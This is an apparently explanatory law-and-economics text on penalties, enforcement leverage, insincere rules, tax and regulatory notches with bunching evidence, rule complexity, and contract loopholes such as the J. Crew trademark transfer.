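If rule-breakers are fined 10 percent of the time (p) and law-abiding people 2 percent of the time (w), deterring a $100 gain takes a fine of $1,250, instead of the $1,000 that would be enough without wrongful fines. Each law-abiding person can then expect to lose $25. Raising the fine to make up for the errors also makes each wrongful fine larger. In experiments where participants chose whether to steal from one another, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) found that wrongful penalties weakened deterrence more than missed thefts did. This is a particular concern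 for designers who want to punish exploits, because an exploit can look very much like ordinary planning.

Stigler's best-known objection to high penalties is that they can weaken marginal deterrence, which keeps someone who commits a small offence from committing a larger one. Stigler wrote that a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 might just as well take $5,000.

Suppose a firm can commit either a small breach worth $300 or a large one worth $400, enforcers catch one breach in ten, and the law caps fines at $2,000. If both breaches carry the maximum fine, the firm nets $100 on average from the small one and $200 from the large one, so it commits the large one. Cutting the fine for the small breach to $500 raises the firm's net gain from it to $250, so the firm chooses it over the large one. A mother uses the same approach when she stops punishing her son for drinking at home so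 that he won't drink somewhere more dangerous. But the lower fine also leads some firms to commit small breaches they would otherwise have avoided, such as a firm that would gain only $100 from one.

If a tax authority punished aggressive schemes as severely as forged invoices, a taxpayer determined to try one or the other would lose a reason to prefer the scheme, which he could at least disclose.

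### Hiding and leaving

So far the agent has only chosen between complying and risking the penalty. He can also spend money to make the penalty less likely. The original $1,000 fine just deters a gain of $100 when p is 10 percent. If the agent can halve p by spending $30 on concealment, his expected penalty falls to $50, and the exploit now brings him $20. If the fine were $400, the same concealment would save him only $20 and he would not buy it. Higher fines therefore make hiding more worthwhile. The designer can restore deterrence here with a fine of $1,400, but only if the agent can't buy still better concealment. The user of a loophole may not have to hide anything, because he can instead spend the $30 on lawyers who make it less likely that a court will find him liable.

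People can also respond to a penalty by giving up the regulated activity. *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) gives the example of a landlord who has never discriminated against anyone but stops renting out homes because a court might wrongly find that he has. The paper shows that a higher penalty can leave fewer people complying.

In one example, scaled here to dollars, an inspector checks everyone but reaches the wrong conclusion a quarter of the time. Agents' compliance costs are spread evenly from zero to $1,000. Some agents gain $1,500 from the activity before any costs or penalties, and others gain $500. If the penalty is $1,000, agents who comply still expect to pay $250 in mistaken penalties, while violators expect to pay $750. Half the high-benefit agents comply and half violate. Low-benefit agents would lose money by violating, so they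 comply if it costs them less than $250 and otherwise stay out.

Doubling the penalty makes all the high-benefit agents comply. But mistaken penalties now cost a complying agent $500 on average, which is everything the low-benefit agents had to gain, so they all leave. The table shows the results for 20 high-benefit and 80 low-benefit agents. Its last row replaces the penalty with a reward for everyone the inspector believes has complied.

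| Incentive | Comply | Violate | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 penalty | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| $2,000 penalty | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| $1,000 reward | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The higher penalty raises the compliance rate among participants from 75 to 100 percent, but ten fewer agents comply, so a regulator who looked only at participants would overrate it. The reward leads every agent to participate, including many violators who hope the inspector will make a mistake in their favour.

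The total number of compliers falls only if more than two thirds of agents are of the low-benefit kind. An error rate of one in four is also high. Without errors, raising the penalty would not drive away people who comply. Whether leaving is bad also depends on the activity. Society loses when an honest landlord leaves the market, but it may gain when a factory that could survive only by polluting illegally closes.

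### Inspecting past violators more often

Since F has limits and raising p is expensive, several economists and lawyers have looked for ways to deter more with the same penalty. The economist Winston Harrington proposed one in 1988 to explain a puzzle about the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). As *Regulatory Dealing* summarises it, the agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of complying, but firms still complied much of the time.

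In Harrington's model, firms are divided into two groups, and a violation can affect how the regulator treats a firm later. In the version that Garvie and Keeler describe, a first offence carries no fine but moves the firm into a group that faces heavier monitoring and the maximum fine. The firm can return to the first group by complying.

An invented example shows why this works. Complying costs a firm $100 a month, and the law caps fines at $400. Each month the regulator inspects a random 10 percent of firms in the ordinary group and 20 percent in the target group. A firm leaves the target group the first time an inspector finds it complying. By Becker's condition, firms in the target group should not comply either, because the expected fine is only $80 a month. But a firm that keeps violating stays in the target group and loses an average of $80 a month indefinitely. If it complies, it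 pays $100 a month for five months on average, then returns to the ordinary group, where it can violate freely for ten months on average before an inspector catches it. Complying whenever it is in the target group therefore costs the firm about $33 a month over the long run, so a patient firm prefers to do that.

The firm then complies a third of the time and never pays a fine. On average, the regulator inspects it in 13 percent of months. If the regulator had inspected every firm at that rate regardless of its record, the expected fine would have been $53 and the firm would never have complied. Economists call the extra compliance gained by basing inspections on a firm's record enforcement leverage.

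By the same arithmetic, the firm still deliberately violates the rules two thirds of the time, which is a weakness. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) found that Harrington's result relies heavily on his assumptions that all firms are identical and that their compliance costs are known, and may fail without them. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), laboratory participants were moved between two such groups, and their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted. *Regulatory Dealing* suggests a rival explanation for the puzzle, that the EPA may have tolerated some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

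The most detailed evidence from practice supports the general idea. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) studies how the EPA enforced air pollution law between 2007 and 2013. The agency designates plants with serious or repeated violations as "high priority violators", inspects them more often and fines them more heavily. In 2011, for example, a Texas oil refinery received this status after a closed valve led to a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The status doubled its fine for a minor release the following year. The EPA removed the status in 2013, after the refinery had made two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

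The data cover 107,705 plants, and only 4.2 percent of them ever became high priority violators. These plants invested in cleaner equipment in 17.5 percent of quarters, compared with 4.9 percent for ordinary violators. Part of that difference must be because they had worse problems to fix, so Blundell and his co-authors estimated what investment, inspections and fines cost each kind of plant and then simulated other policies. If the EPA had ignored plants' records but collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would have been 164 percent higher. Keeping damage at its actual level would have required 519 percent more in fines. These figures depend on the model, since no regulator tried the alternative, but they are so large that the benefit of considering plants' records could remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

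However, Shimshack and Ward (2018) estimate from water pollution data that one more sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators. These violators seldom break the rules, so the regulator can threaten all of them and rarely has to carry out the threat. They are not much more afraid of sanctions than frequent violators are. The other study is about abolishing escalation, while this one is about where to aim an additional sanction. A regulator could accept both findings by escalating penalties for repeat offenders while also penalising first offences, which Harrington's scheme leaves unpunished.

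The scheme has a more basic limitation with loopholes because it relies on a record of violations, and a firm that stays within a rule's wording doesn't acquire one.

### Making the penalty depend on how well the agent hid

Harrington's scheme adjusts p to the agent's record. In 2006 Alex Raskolnikov proposed adjusting F to how hard the offence was to detect. A taxpayer can hide a false claim by mixing it with genuine ones, and an ordinary penalty does not depend on how well he hid it. Raskolnikov's "self-adjusting" penalty is higher when the false part is a smaller share of the total claimed.

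Suppose a consultant saves $300 in tax by adding $1,000 of invented travel to her expenses, and assume that the chance of detection is half the false share of her claim. If she has $1,000 of genuine travel, half the claim is false and the chance of detection is 25 percent, so a sanction of $1,200 deters her. If she has $9,000 of genuine travel, only a tenth is false and the chance of detection is 5 percent, so the sanction has to be $6,000. A fixed sanction of $1,200 would then cost her only $60 on average. If the sanction is based on the false share, the authority does not have to estimate the chance of detection separately for every taxpayer, because an auditor who has found the invented travel can see what share of the claim it was.

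However, this makes the penalty harshest for people whose claims are mostly true, which judges may find hard to accept. An honest mistake in a long list of expenses also looks like a well-hidden lie. The design works only if the false share of a claim predicts how likely it is to be detected. It does little to deter a tax scheme that the taxpayer openly discloses, where the uncertainty is over what the law means.

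### Rules stricter than the designer wants

Gilbert's "insincere rules" change neither the inspection rate nor the scale of fines. A rule is insincere when it demands something different from what the designer wants, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour set by a legislature that wants people to drive at 55.

A stricter rule can raise the penalty for the same conduct by making it a larger violation. Missouri's fine for speeding was $20 at 5 miles per hour over the limit and $30 at 10 over. Lowering a limit from 55 to 50 therefore raises the fine for driving at 60 from $20 to $30, without any change to the schedule of fines.

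Gilbert's main model concerns a factory that wants to pollute as much as it can. Let r be the level of pollution the government wants, m the fine for each unit above the cap, and e the cost of taking action against the factory. The government acts only if the fine will cover that cost, so the factory can safely exceed the cap by e/m. A government that wants r should therefore set the cap at

r − e/m.

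If a regulator wants to limit pollution to 50 units, but the fine is $1 a unit and enforcement costs $10, an honest cap of 50 produces 60 units of pollution. An insincere cap of 40 produces the intended 50. Raising the fine to $10 a unit would work almost as well, with 51 units under the honest cap. Insincere rules are most useful where law or politics prevents a large fine for each unit of violation.

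This mechanism works even if the factory knows what the government wants, but a second one depends on deception. Suppose the cap is 50, the government would prefer 60, and enforcement means a court order to obey the cap exactly. If the factory believes the government wants 50, it expects strict enforcement and emits 55. If it learns the truth, it emits 70, because the government has little reason to enforce a cap it considers too low. The government gets closer to 60 by hiding its preference, but once the factory discovers that preference, an honest cap of 60 would have worked better.

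Both mechanisms burden people who obey the law as written. Conscientious drivers go 45, slower than anyone wanted, while calculating drivers go 55. Gilbert replies that people this obedient may be rare and that driving too slowly may do less harm than driving too fast. The helmet law, which almost every rider obeyed, is evidence against the first reply. The second reply is stronger, but whether it holds depends on the rule. A bedtime half an hour too early does little damage, but an overly strict emissions cap could close a factory the government wanted to keep open.

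Gilbert also concedes that insincere rules are dishonest, and that an elected official may prefer a popular rule that fails to an unpopular one that works. His real-world examples, such as curfews with grace periods and tax record-keeping requirements that officials do not fully enforce, are consistent with the theory, but he does not show that anyone designed them as insincere rules. A stricter numerical limit also helps only if the agent gains by exceeding it. The riders who strapped helmets to their arms, for example, could have done the same under almost any standard for helmet strength.

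## Thresholds and the reward for staying just inside the line

An insincere rule moves a limit, which changes where calculating agents stop. How many of them adjust, and by how much, depends on what happens when they cross the limit. The tax law professor Shaviro (2010) imagined a 10 percent income tax that applies only to people who earn $100,000 or more. If they owe it on all their income, someone whose earnings rise from $99,999.99 to $100,000 owes $10,000 in tax because of one extra cent. If they owe it only on income above $100,000, the tax on the next cent is a tenth of a cent.

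A notch is a point where a small change in conduct causes a jump in what the agent pays or receives, like the $10,000 bill for one cent. At a kink, only the marginal rate (the rate on the next dollar) changes, so the total bill does not jump. US income tax brackets are kinks, but Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, estimates from his own teaching that at least half of undergraduates starting a public finance class think the brackets are notches, and about a quarter still think so at the end.

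A notch, unlike a kink, can make people worse off for earning more. Under the tax on all income, someone who earns $105,000 keeps $94,500, and he would have to earn about $111,111 to keep as much as someone just below the $100,000 line. Nobody who understands the tax and controls his own income should earn between those two amounts. Economists call such a range strictly dominated, because a person in it could have more money and more free time by earning less.

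### How far people go to cross

Suppose that being on the right side of a line is worth T, and that each unit of adjustment costs k. An agent who is d units away pays kd to cross, so he crosses if kd < T, which means

d < T/k.

If T is $10,000 and k is $500, everyone within 20 units of the line crosses. An agent one unit away spends $500 to gain $10,000, while one 19 units away spends $9,500 and nets only $500. In the earlier formula for net gain, T is the benefit G and kd is the cost K of carrying out the exploit. The expected penalty is zero because an agent just inside the line has complied.

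If there is one agent at each unit, the 20 who cross move 10 units on average and spend about $100,000 in total. Doubling the jump leads twice as many agents to cross and makes them move twice as far on average, so they spend four times as much. In general, they spend a total of T²/2k.

Sometimes the designer wants people to move just inside the line, as when a driver slows down to stay under a speed limit. But a notch, where the tax or reward jumps at a threshold, can reward even useful changes by the wrong amount. The US Gas Guzzler Tax applies to cars that get less than 22.4 miles per gallon, and it jumps by about $800 on average each time a car's rating drops from a decimal of .5 to .4. A manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to improve a car that is a tenth of a mile per gallon short of the next line, but almost no reason to improve one that is far from any line. Slemrod reports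 an estimate he made with the economist James Sallee that the notches paid manufacturers an average of $4,720 per mile per gallon, when the benefit to society justified $800, so the changes they induced cost more than they were worth.

### Estimating responses from the pile-up

Those who change their behavior because of a notch tend to cluster just inside the line. Economists call this bunching and use it to estimate how strongly people respond to the notch. They count how many people report each level of income, then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out those near the notch, to estimate how many people would report each level without it. The actual counts are higher than the curve just inside the line and lower just outside it.

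This is the T/k calculation in reverse. If the curve predicts one agent per unit and there are 20 extra agents at the line, they probably came from the nearest 20 units, so T/k is 20. A researcher who knows that T is $10,000 can then infer that k is $500. The inference depends on the curve being right, and economists are still refining the method. For example, *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2018) proposes a general statistical model that handles both kinks and notches.

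Pakistan's income tax suited this method unusually well. It charged one rate on a person's whole income, and the rate rose at every bracket. A self-employed person whose income rose from 500,000 rupees to 500,001 owed another 12,500 rupees in tax. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) studies how taxpayers responded to these jumps, called notches. The version of the study in Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, uses every personal income tax return filed for 2006 to 2009, about 4 million. The notches are at round numbers, which many self-employed people report anyway, so the main estimates leave out people who reported a multiple of 1,000 rupees.

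| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people just below the line, compared with the number normally found in a narrow band of income | 1.7 to 5.5 times | 0.3 to 0.8 times |
| Share of people in dominated ranges who did not respond | 51 to 86 percent | Up to about 90 percent |
| Estimated change in reported income if nothing held people back | 5 to 15 percent | Mostly 2 to 5 percent |

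The columns are not quite comparable, because wage earners faced smaller jumps. But employers also report most wages to the tax authority, and an employee on a fixed contract cannot easily work a few hours less. Kleven's 2016 survey of bunching research, quoted in Hungerman (2021), *Tax Evasion, Efficiency, and Bunching in the Presence of Enforcement Notches*, found the same pattern elsewhere. Bunching can be large where people can avoid or evade tax, but it is tiny or absent where they would have to change what they really earn, so k is usually much lower for changes on paper than for changes in real earnings.

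The more surprising result, in the second row of the table, is that most people in the dominated ranges stayed there, although they could have kept more money by earning less. Kleven and Waseem corrected their estimates for this. If 80 percent of people in a dominated range do not move, only a fifth have responded, and bunching would be five times as large if everyone did. Some had misunderstood the tax. Between 15 and 30 percent of self-employed people in dominated ranges calculated a tax bill that did not match their income, compared with 5 to 10 percent of those just below the lines. Almost everyone had left the dominated ranges after three years. The formula T/k therefore overstates how many people cross at first, and a designer who sees little bunching in a new rule's first year should not expect that to last.

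The same people responded only modestly to ordinary tax rates. Economists measure this response by an elasticity, the percentage change in income when people keep 1 percent more of each extra rupee. Most estimates for the self-employed were between 0.05 and 0.25, so letting them keep 10 percent more would raise their reported income by at most 2.5 percent. The size of the jumps, which the legislature had chosen, caused most of the bunching.

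Pakistan also taxed people as self-employed, at higher rates, if at least half of their income came from self-employment. Many people with both kinds of income reported a share just below half, and the most responsive seem to have cut it by 37 percentage points. A smaller group reported exactly 50 percent and so paid the higher rates. They may have split their income evenly because they did not know the true figures, or they may not have known that this threshold, unlike all the others in the tax, applied the higher rates to people exactly on it.

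### When bunching is a good sign

Heavy bunching does not always mean that a rule is doing harm. Pakistani companies paid tax on either their profits or their turnover, whichever bill was higher. For most years in Waseem's data, the main rates were 35 percent of profits and 0.5 percent of turnover, so the two bills were equal when profits were 1.43 percent of turnover. A company above that point saved 35 rupees in tax for every 100 rupees of costs it invented, while a company below it saved nothing by inventing costs. Companies bunched sharply at 1.43 percent. That point is a kink, since the total bill does not jump there, and it barely changes the reward for producing more. Most of the bunched companies must therefore be ones that would have invented more costs if the turnover tax had not made it pointless.

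Hungerman reaches a similar conclusion about notches in enforcement. In his model, the government catches any false report below a certain income, such as the amount an employer has already reported, and tolerates evasion above it. A worker who earns more than that amount reports exactly that amount. Earning more doesn't change his tax, so a higher rate does not discourage him from working, and more bunching at that amount can mean a more efficient tax. But Hungerman's measure of welfare adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who pays, and who pays would matter to employees whose employers report all their income.

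### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy standards are a clearer case of a notch defeating a rule's purpose. They require less of heavier cars, because a uniform standard would be much harder for large cars to meet. The requirement falls in steps as weight rises. Until the government introduced new standards in 2009, the requirement dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre at 1,520 kilograms, so a manufacturer could get a much easier target for a 1,500-kilogram car by adding 20 kilograms.

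*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found that cars became heavier in response to weight-based fuel-economy standards. The 2014 working paper of the same title covers every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 versions a year. It estimates that there were 3.75 times as many versions at 1,520 kilograms as a smooth distribution of weights would predict, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kilograms. The pile-ups were so sharp that manufacturers must have been able to control weight to within 10 kilograms. When new standards moved the weight thresholds, the pile-ups moved with them, which is hard to explain except as a response to the rule.

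The working paper estimates that the standards led manufacturers to add an average of 110 kilograms to about 10 percent of vehicles. Heavier cars use more fuel, which the standards were meant to save, and are more dangerous to everyone outside them. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the extra deaths at around $1 billion a year. That figure is rougher than the evidence of bunching because it combines their results with a separate estimate of how weight affects fatal accidents. It also assumes that 10 percent of models means 10 percent of sales, although the data do not include sales by model.

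### Shrinking the reward for crossing

To get fewer agents to cross the threshold, a designer can spread the jump out or tie it to something that costs more to change. The table compares some options in the example with a $10,000 advantage, a cost of $500 per unit and one agent at each unit.

| Rule | Agents who move | Average distance | Total spent on moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of $10,000 | 20 | 10 units | $100,000 |
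| Four jumps of $2,500, 10 units apart | 20 | 2.5 units | $25,000 |
| Steady slope over 10 units | 20 | 10 units | $100,000 |
| Steady slope over 40 units | 0 | – | $0 |
| One jump, but each unit costs $5,000 | 2 | 1 unit | $10,000 |

Replacing a single threshold with a slope works only if the slope is gentle enough. Suppose each unit of adjustment costs $500. If a $10,000 reward is spread over 40 units, each unit earns $250, so nobody adjusts. If it is spread over 10 units, each earns $1,000, and agents adjust by all 10, just as they would have crossed the single threshold. In practice the first unit often costs less than the tenth, so even a gentle slope will lead many people to adjust a little.

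The US Congress made this kind of change to a tax credit for first-time home buyers. Single buyers could at first claim up to $8,000 if their income was no higher than $75,000. When Congress extended the credit, it replaced the cut-off with a gradual reduction. If the credit shrinks to nothing over $20,000 of income, a buyer in that range loses 40 cents of credit for each extra dollar earned, on top of ordinary tax. That is much better than losing $8,000 for earning one extra dollar, but it affects everyone in the range instead of only those near the line.

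Several small steps do not reduce the number of people who move, as the table shows, but each person moves less. Japan's new standards had more and narrower steps than the old ones. Excluding very small cars, the average weight increase at a line ranged from 52 to 147 kilograms under the old standards and from 50 to 92 under the new ones. Part of this drop comes from the method, because Ito and Sallee assumed that no car moved up by more than one step.

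Smoothing a threshold does less good when the rule is based on the wrong attribute. Since 2012, the United States has set fuel-economy targets that fall smoothly as a car's footprint, the area between its tyres, increases. Manufacturers therefore gain a little from every square inch they add, though no single inch brings a windfall. In a simulation by Ito and Sallee, weight-based targets did better than a uniform standard if manufacturers could not trade compliance. But a uniform standard did better still if manufacturers that exceeded it could sell the surplus to those that fell short, because trading kept costs down without rewarding weight.

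A threshold works best when it depends on an attribute that people can't change. Canada once paid higher social assistance to people over 30 than to younger people, who could not change their age to qualify. People can get around a threshold based on floor space, even though walls are expensive to move. In 2010, one zone of Jerusalem taxed apartments of up to 120 square metres at 40.68 shekels per square metre and larger ones at 54.70, so crossing the limit raised the annual bill by about 1,682 shekels. Slemrod passes on an anecdote that some residents bought two adjacent apartments, each below the limit, and knocked down the walls between them to make a larger home that was still taxed as two small apartments.

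When similar goods are taxed differently, manufacturers can invent new goods that qualify for the lower tax. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and manufacturers produced a three-wheeled "motorcycle" with benches for up to eight passengers. Chile taxed cars much more than panel trucks, so panel trucks with windows and upholstered back seats soon went on sale. Kleven and Slemrod, in *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2017), study where to draw the line between such goods. Slemrod summarises one of their results as showing that the line should be close to the low-tax good. If a "motorcycle" may have only two wheels and two seats, a manufacturer has to remove so much from a car to qualify that buyers would rather pay the higher tax. They also find that the more similar two goods are, the smaller their tax difference should be.

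Measuring conduct over a longer period makes it harder to gain by shifting dates. Suppose a salesman earns a $10,000 bonus in any year in which he sells 100 machines. If he sells 110 this year and expects to sell 90 next year, he can record ten of this year's sales in January and collect two bonuses instead of one. The timing would not matter if his employer paid $20,000 for selling 200 machines over two years. But a salesman who has sold 195 near the end of the second year would then lose $20,000 if he failed to sell five more, twice what he would lose by missing an annual target. A longer period works best where changing dates is easy and changing real results is hard, as it was for the Heinz managers who shipped orders early.

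### Blurring the line

A designer can also leave agents unsure where the line is, as a standard often does. In an example from the law professor David Weisbach, an owner has to hold property in a partnership for two years to get a tax advantage. Blurring the two-year line replaces one large incentive with many small ones, which can increase or decrease the total distortion.

To see why, suppose the advantage is worth $10,000 and an owner who would rather take the property out loses $500 for each month he waits. With a sharp line at 24 months, everyone who would otherwise have taken the property out between months 4 and 24 waits until month 24. Now suppose the law instead requires him to hold the property "long enough", and the chance that a court agrees he has done so rises steadily from zero at 12 months to certainty at 36. Each extra month in that period raises his expected gain by $10,000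 ÷ 24, or about $417. That is less than the $500 he loses by waiting, so nobody waits.

For owners who lose only $300 a month, the result is the opposite. With the sharp line, an owner who wanted to leave after 20 months waits another four, and an owner who wanted to leave after 28 leaves as planned. With the blurred line, each additional month gains them more than the $300 it costs, so both wait until month 36. Their combined delay rises from 4 months to 24. Which rule is better depends on how many owners of each kind there are.

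The uncertainty also affects people who were not trying to save tax. An owner who holds the property for 30 months for business reasons is certain to get the advantage under the two-year rule but has a one-in-four chance of losing it under the vague one. The legislature could avoid this by granting one twenty-fourth of the advantage for each month after the twelfth. Owners who care only about the average outcome would behave as they do under the vague rule, and nobody would have to risk losing the advantage in court.

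A designer can replace a threshold with a gradual slope only where the attribute can be quantified. US tax law distinguishes employees from independent contractors by a test with twenty factors, many of them hard or impossible to measure, and there is no obvious way to grade the treatment between the two categories. Vague lines also tend to become clearer. Slemrod points out that rulings gradually establish which combinations of facts fall on which side, and people then bunch just inside the line.

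### Why designers keep sharp lines

Sharp lines are easy to know and apply. An owner can count 24 months, and a tax office can check the count without asking why he waited. Most income taxes cover a whole year, so taxpayers rarely have to prove which day they earned something.

Sharp lines also limit the number of disputes, although people near a line have more at stake. Slemrod compares this to grading. If a professor gives marks out of 100, every student has a reason to argue for one more point. With letter grades, only students near a boundary do, but they argue harder.

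A precise rule is also hard for officials to bend. An official who decides whether an owner held property "long enough" can favour a friend or take a bribe, and it will be hard to prove he decided wrongly. If the rule requires two years and he accepts 23 months, anyone who sees the file can spot the mistake.

A notch may even be the cheaper way to encourage something. The economists Alan Blinder and Harvey Rosen argued in 1985 that a government that subsidises every charitable gift spends much of the money on gifts people would have made anyway. It spends less on those gifts if it pays only when someone gives more than a set amount.

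Other arguments for notches are weaker. Slemrod found little evidence on whether people notice and understand a single line more easily than a gradual schedule, and taxpayers in Pakistan often misunderstood the lines they faced. Smooth schedules are also simple enough to use, since software can do the arithmetic. In 2010, Germany's marginal tax rate rose continuously from 14 to 24 percent between €8,004 and €13,469 of income.

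The choice depends on how many people are near the line and how many would have to comply with its replacement. In the running example, 20 agents waste $100,000 by crossing a single line. If a gentle slope stopped all of them but required 10,000 people to keep records at $15 each per year, it would cost $150,000, and the designer should keep the notch.

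## How detail and simplicity affect the number of loopholes

A designer who keeps sharp lines still has to decide how many to draw. Economists of law measure a rule's complexity by the number of distinctions it makes between kinds of conduct. A speed limit that varies with the road, the weather and the vehicle is therefore more complex than a single limit for every road. Complexity in this sense is different from length, because a badly written rule can go on for pages without distinguishing anything. It is also different from how much of a rule's content is fixed in advance. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, notes that tax codes, which fix their content in advance, make far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked how much each person should pay.

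### What a distinction is worth

*A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow, 1995) analyses the value of detail. A detailed rule can treat harmful conduct more severely than mild conduct, but people have to spend time or money learning how it applies to them, so some never learn the details. Courts also have to spend more on applying it.

Imagine factories that each want to dump one load of waste. Half of the loads are mild and would do $100 of harm, and half are toxic and would do $900. A factory can find out which kind it has only by paying $60 for a test. A simple rule charges every factory $500, the average harm. A detailed rule charges $100 for mild waste and $900 for toxic waste.

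| Factory's gain from dumping | Under the simple rule | Under the detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | Does not dump | Neither tests nor dumps |
| $500 | Breaks even | Tests, dumps only mild waste and nets $140 on average |
| $850 | Dumps and nets $350 | Dumps without testing and nets $350 on average |

Testing pays only for factories that would gain between $220 and $780. The others behave as they would have under the simple rule. If the test cost $200 or more, no factory would take it, so the distinction would not improve any factory's behavior.

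If 100 factories have gains spread evenly from zero to $1,000, 56 would test. Because each charge equals the harm, society gains the same amount as the factories, which is $3,920 more than under the simple rule after paying for the tests. The designer should make the distinction if writing and enforcing it costs less than $3,920.

Kaplow concludes that high compliance costs are poor evidence of too much detail. The 56 factories spend $3,360 on tests because the results are useful to them. Very low costs could be a worse sign, since they may mean nobody bothers to learn the rule. But widespread ignorance does little harm if the people who matter most are well informed. Most drivers never learn the rules on routes for hazardous cargo, but those who carry it regularly do.

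The factories in this example can learn what kind of waste they have, but they can't disguise it. Kaplow's model leaves out agents who search a rule for gaps. He did note that some people learn a detailed rule only to decide what to report, and that people may spend too much on information that helps them avoid a sanction.

Now suppose a $150 additive makes toxic waste qualify as mild without making it less harmful. A factory that knows its waste is toxic and would gain $400 by dumping it would not have dumped it under the simple rule. Under the detailed rule, it pays $150 for the additive and $100 for dumping, profits by $150 and does $900 of harm. As with a notch, the distinction withstands this exploit only if disguising the waste costs more than the $800 difference between the two charges.

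### Transactions that a gap makes common

David Weisbach explained in 1999 why it is risky for tax rules to ignore rare cases, with the example of an arrangement that tax lawyers call a "mixing bowl" partnership.

One investor owns land worth $1 million that she bought for $200,000, and another owns a patent worth the same. If they trade directly and the tax on gains is 20 percent, she owes $160,000. But partners can usually put property into a partnership, and take property out, without paying tax at that point, because legislatures don't want taxes to stop people from pooling their assets in a business. To make the same trade but postpone the tax, the investors form a partnership, contribute the land and the patent, and later each take out what the other put in.

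How often people did something before a rule existed is a bad guide to how much a gap in the rule will cost. Without a tax advantage, business partners would rarely leave with each other's property. If only ten pairs a year did so, a rule that taxed them wrongly would postpone perhaps $1.6 million in tax, and few legislators would want to add several pages to the tax code for that. But if advisers can arrange the swap for $20,000, the investor can gain up to $140,000, and thousands of others may want to do the same. Weisbach concluded that tax rules must cover transactions that would rarely occur if the rules didn't exist, which makes the rules more complex. A standard that let courts treat such swaps as sales could be shorter.

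Congress responded to mixing bowls by adding more detailed rules. One provision now taxes the original owner if the partnership gives her property to another partner within seven years, so partners can avoid this tax by waiting until the seven years have passed. Kaplow acknowledged that complexity may be unavoidable when people devise complicated schemes to get around simple tax rules. He added that a more complex system could even save money overall if it discouraged enough of these schemes, because people would spend less on them.

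### When permissions combine

Each new provision can also change the effect of existing ones. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten rules make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check a pair, the ten rules take about 11 hours and the hundred take more than 1,200. A hundred rules also contain 161,700 groups of three. Most pairs don't interact, and a designer can try to keep it that way. Splitting a hundred rules into ten independent chapters of ten leaves only 450 pairs to check.

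The clothing retailer J. Crew profited from this kind of interaction in 2016. It had renegotiated a $1.5 billion loan in 2014, with its trademarks as part of the collateral. When the company got into financial trouble, its advisers searched the 87,000-word loan agreement and found a loophole (Ayotte and Badawi 2024, *Loopholes in Complex Contracts*).

The agreement let J. Crew and the subsidiaries that guaranteed the loan invest up to $150 million in a subsidiary that had not guaranteed it. This was fairly safe for the lenders, because the agreement still restricted how that subsidiary could borrow. But another permission let such a subsidiary pass on everything it received this way to an "unrestricted" subsidiary, which could borrow freely. J. Crew combined these permissions with other capped ones that allowed transfers by the same route, and moved $250 million of trademarks out of the lenders'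 reach. It then offered new bonds backed by the trademarks to its unsecured bondholders, which moved them from behind the lenders to ahead of them in the queue for repayment.

The second permission, later known as the "trap door", was meant to let J. Crew invest in foreign subsidiaries without paying US tax on the profits. It was one of 21 permissions in the section on investments, which could be combined into 210 pairs. A lender with a small share of the loan had little reason to study them all, but a borrower short of cash had a strong reason to, with $250 million at stake. *Obscure contract terms an inadvertent pricing experiment* (Panizza, Choi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the possibility that investors pay little attention to such fine print until default becomes likely. *Contract Hazards* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 200 market experts,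 adds that lenders hesitate to fix known flaws in widely traded contracts because buyers expect the standard terms.

### A simulation of evolving contracts

Lenders can prohibit unrestricted subsidiaries, and some do. But companies also use them for joint ventures and other worthwhile projects. Ayotte and Badawi built a simulation to study the trade-off between allowing useful activity and preventing abuse.

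The simulation uses a board of 100 squares with good and bad investments scattered across it. A bad investment usually lies directly east of a good one. The agent starts in one corner, makes 50 moves and wants to take every investment he finds. His contract has 128 terms, one for each situation he might face, defined by whether there is an investment, a wall or nothing in and around his square. The terms can't depend directly on whether an investment is bad, but its position gives clues. Each term either orders a move or gives the agent autonomy, in which case he takes the investment on his square or heads for the nearest one. A good investment adds 10 points to the contract's score and a bad one subtracts 40.

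Ayotte and Badawi started with 200 principal-agent pairs and random contracts. Contracts with high scores were more likely to become "parents". Each new contract took its first terms from one parent and the rest from another, and each term had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing at random. This imitates how lawyers work, since they seldom write from scratch and prefer to copy terms that have worked. The table gives averages from 100 runs of 300 generations.

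| Generation | Score | Good investments | Bad investments | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 9.3 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 12.9 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 2.02 | 0.14 | 16.6 |
| 300 | 21.9 | 2.95 | 0.19 | 20.2 |

Early contracts prevented bad investments mostly by keeping the agent from exploring. A typical contract from generation 50 let him take one good investment and then sent him around in a small square until the game ended. By generation 300, contracts had sequences of terms that let him take a good investment, step away from the bad one beside it and look for other good ones.

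The later contracts were also more fragile. Ayotte and Badawi took typical contracts and changed their terms to autonomy, one at a time, to imitate drafting mistakes. Over the generations, there were more terms in which a mistake could do serious damage, and the worst single mistake did more harm.

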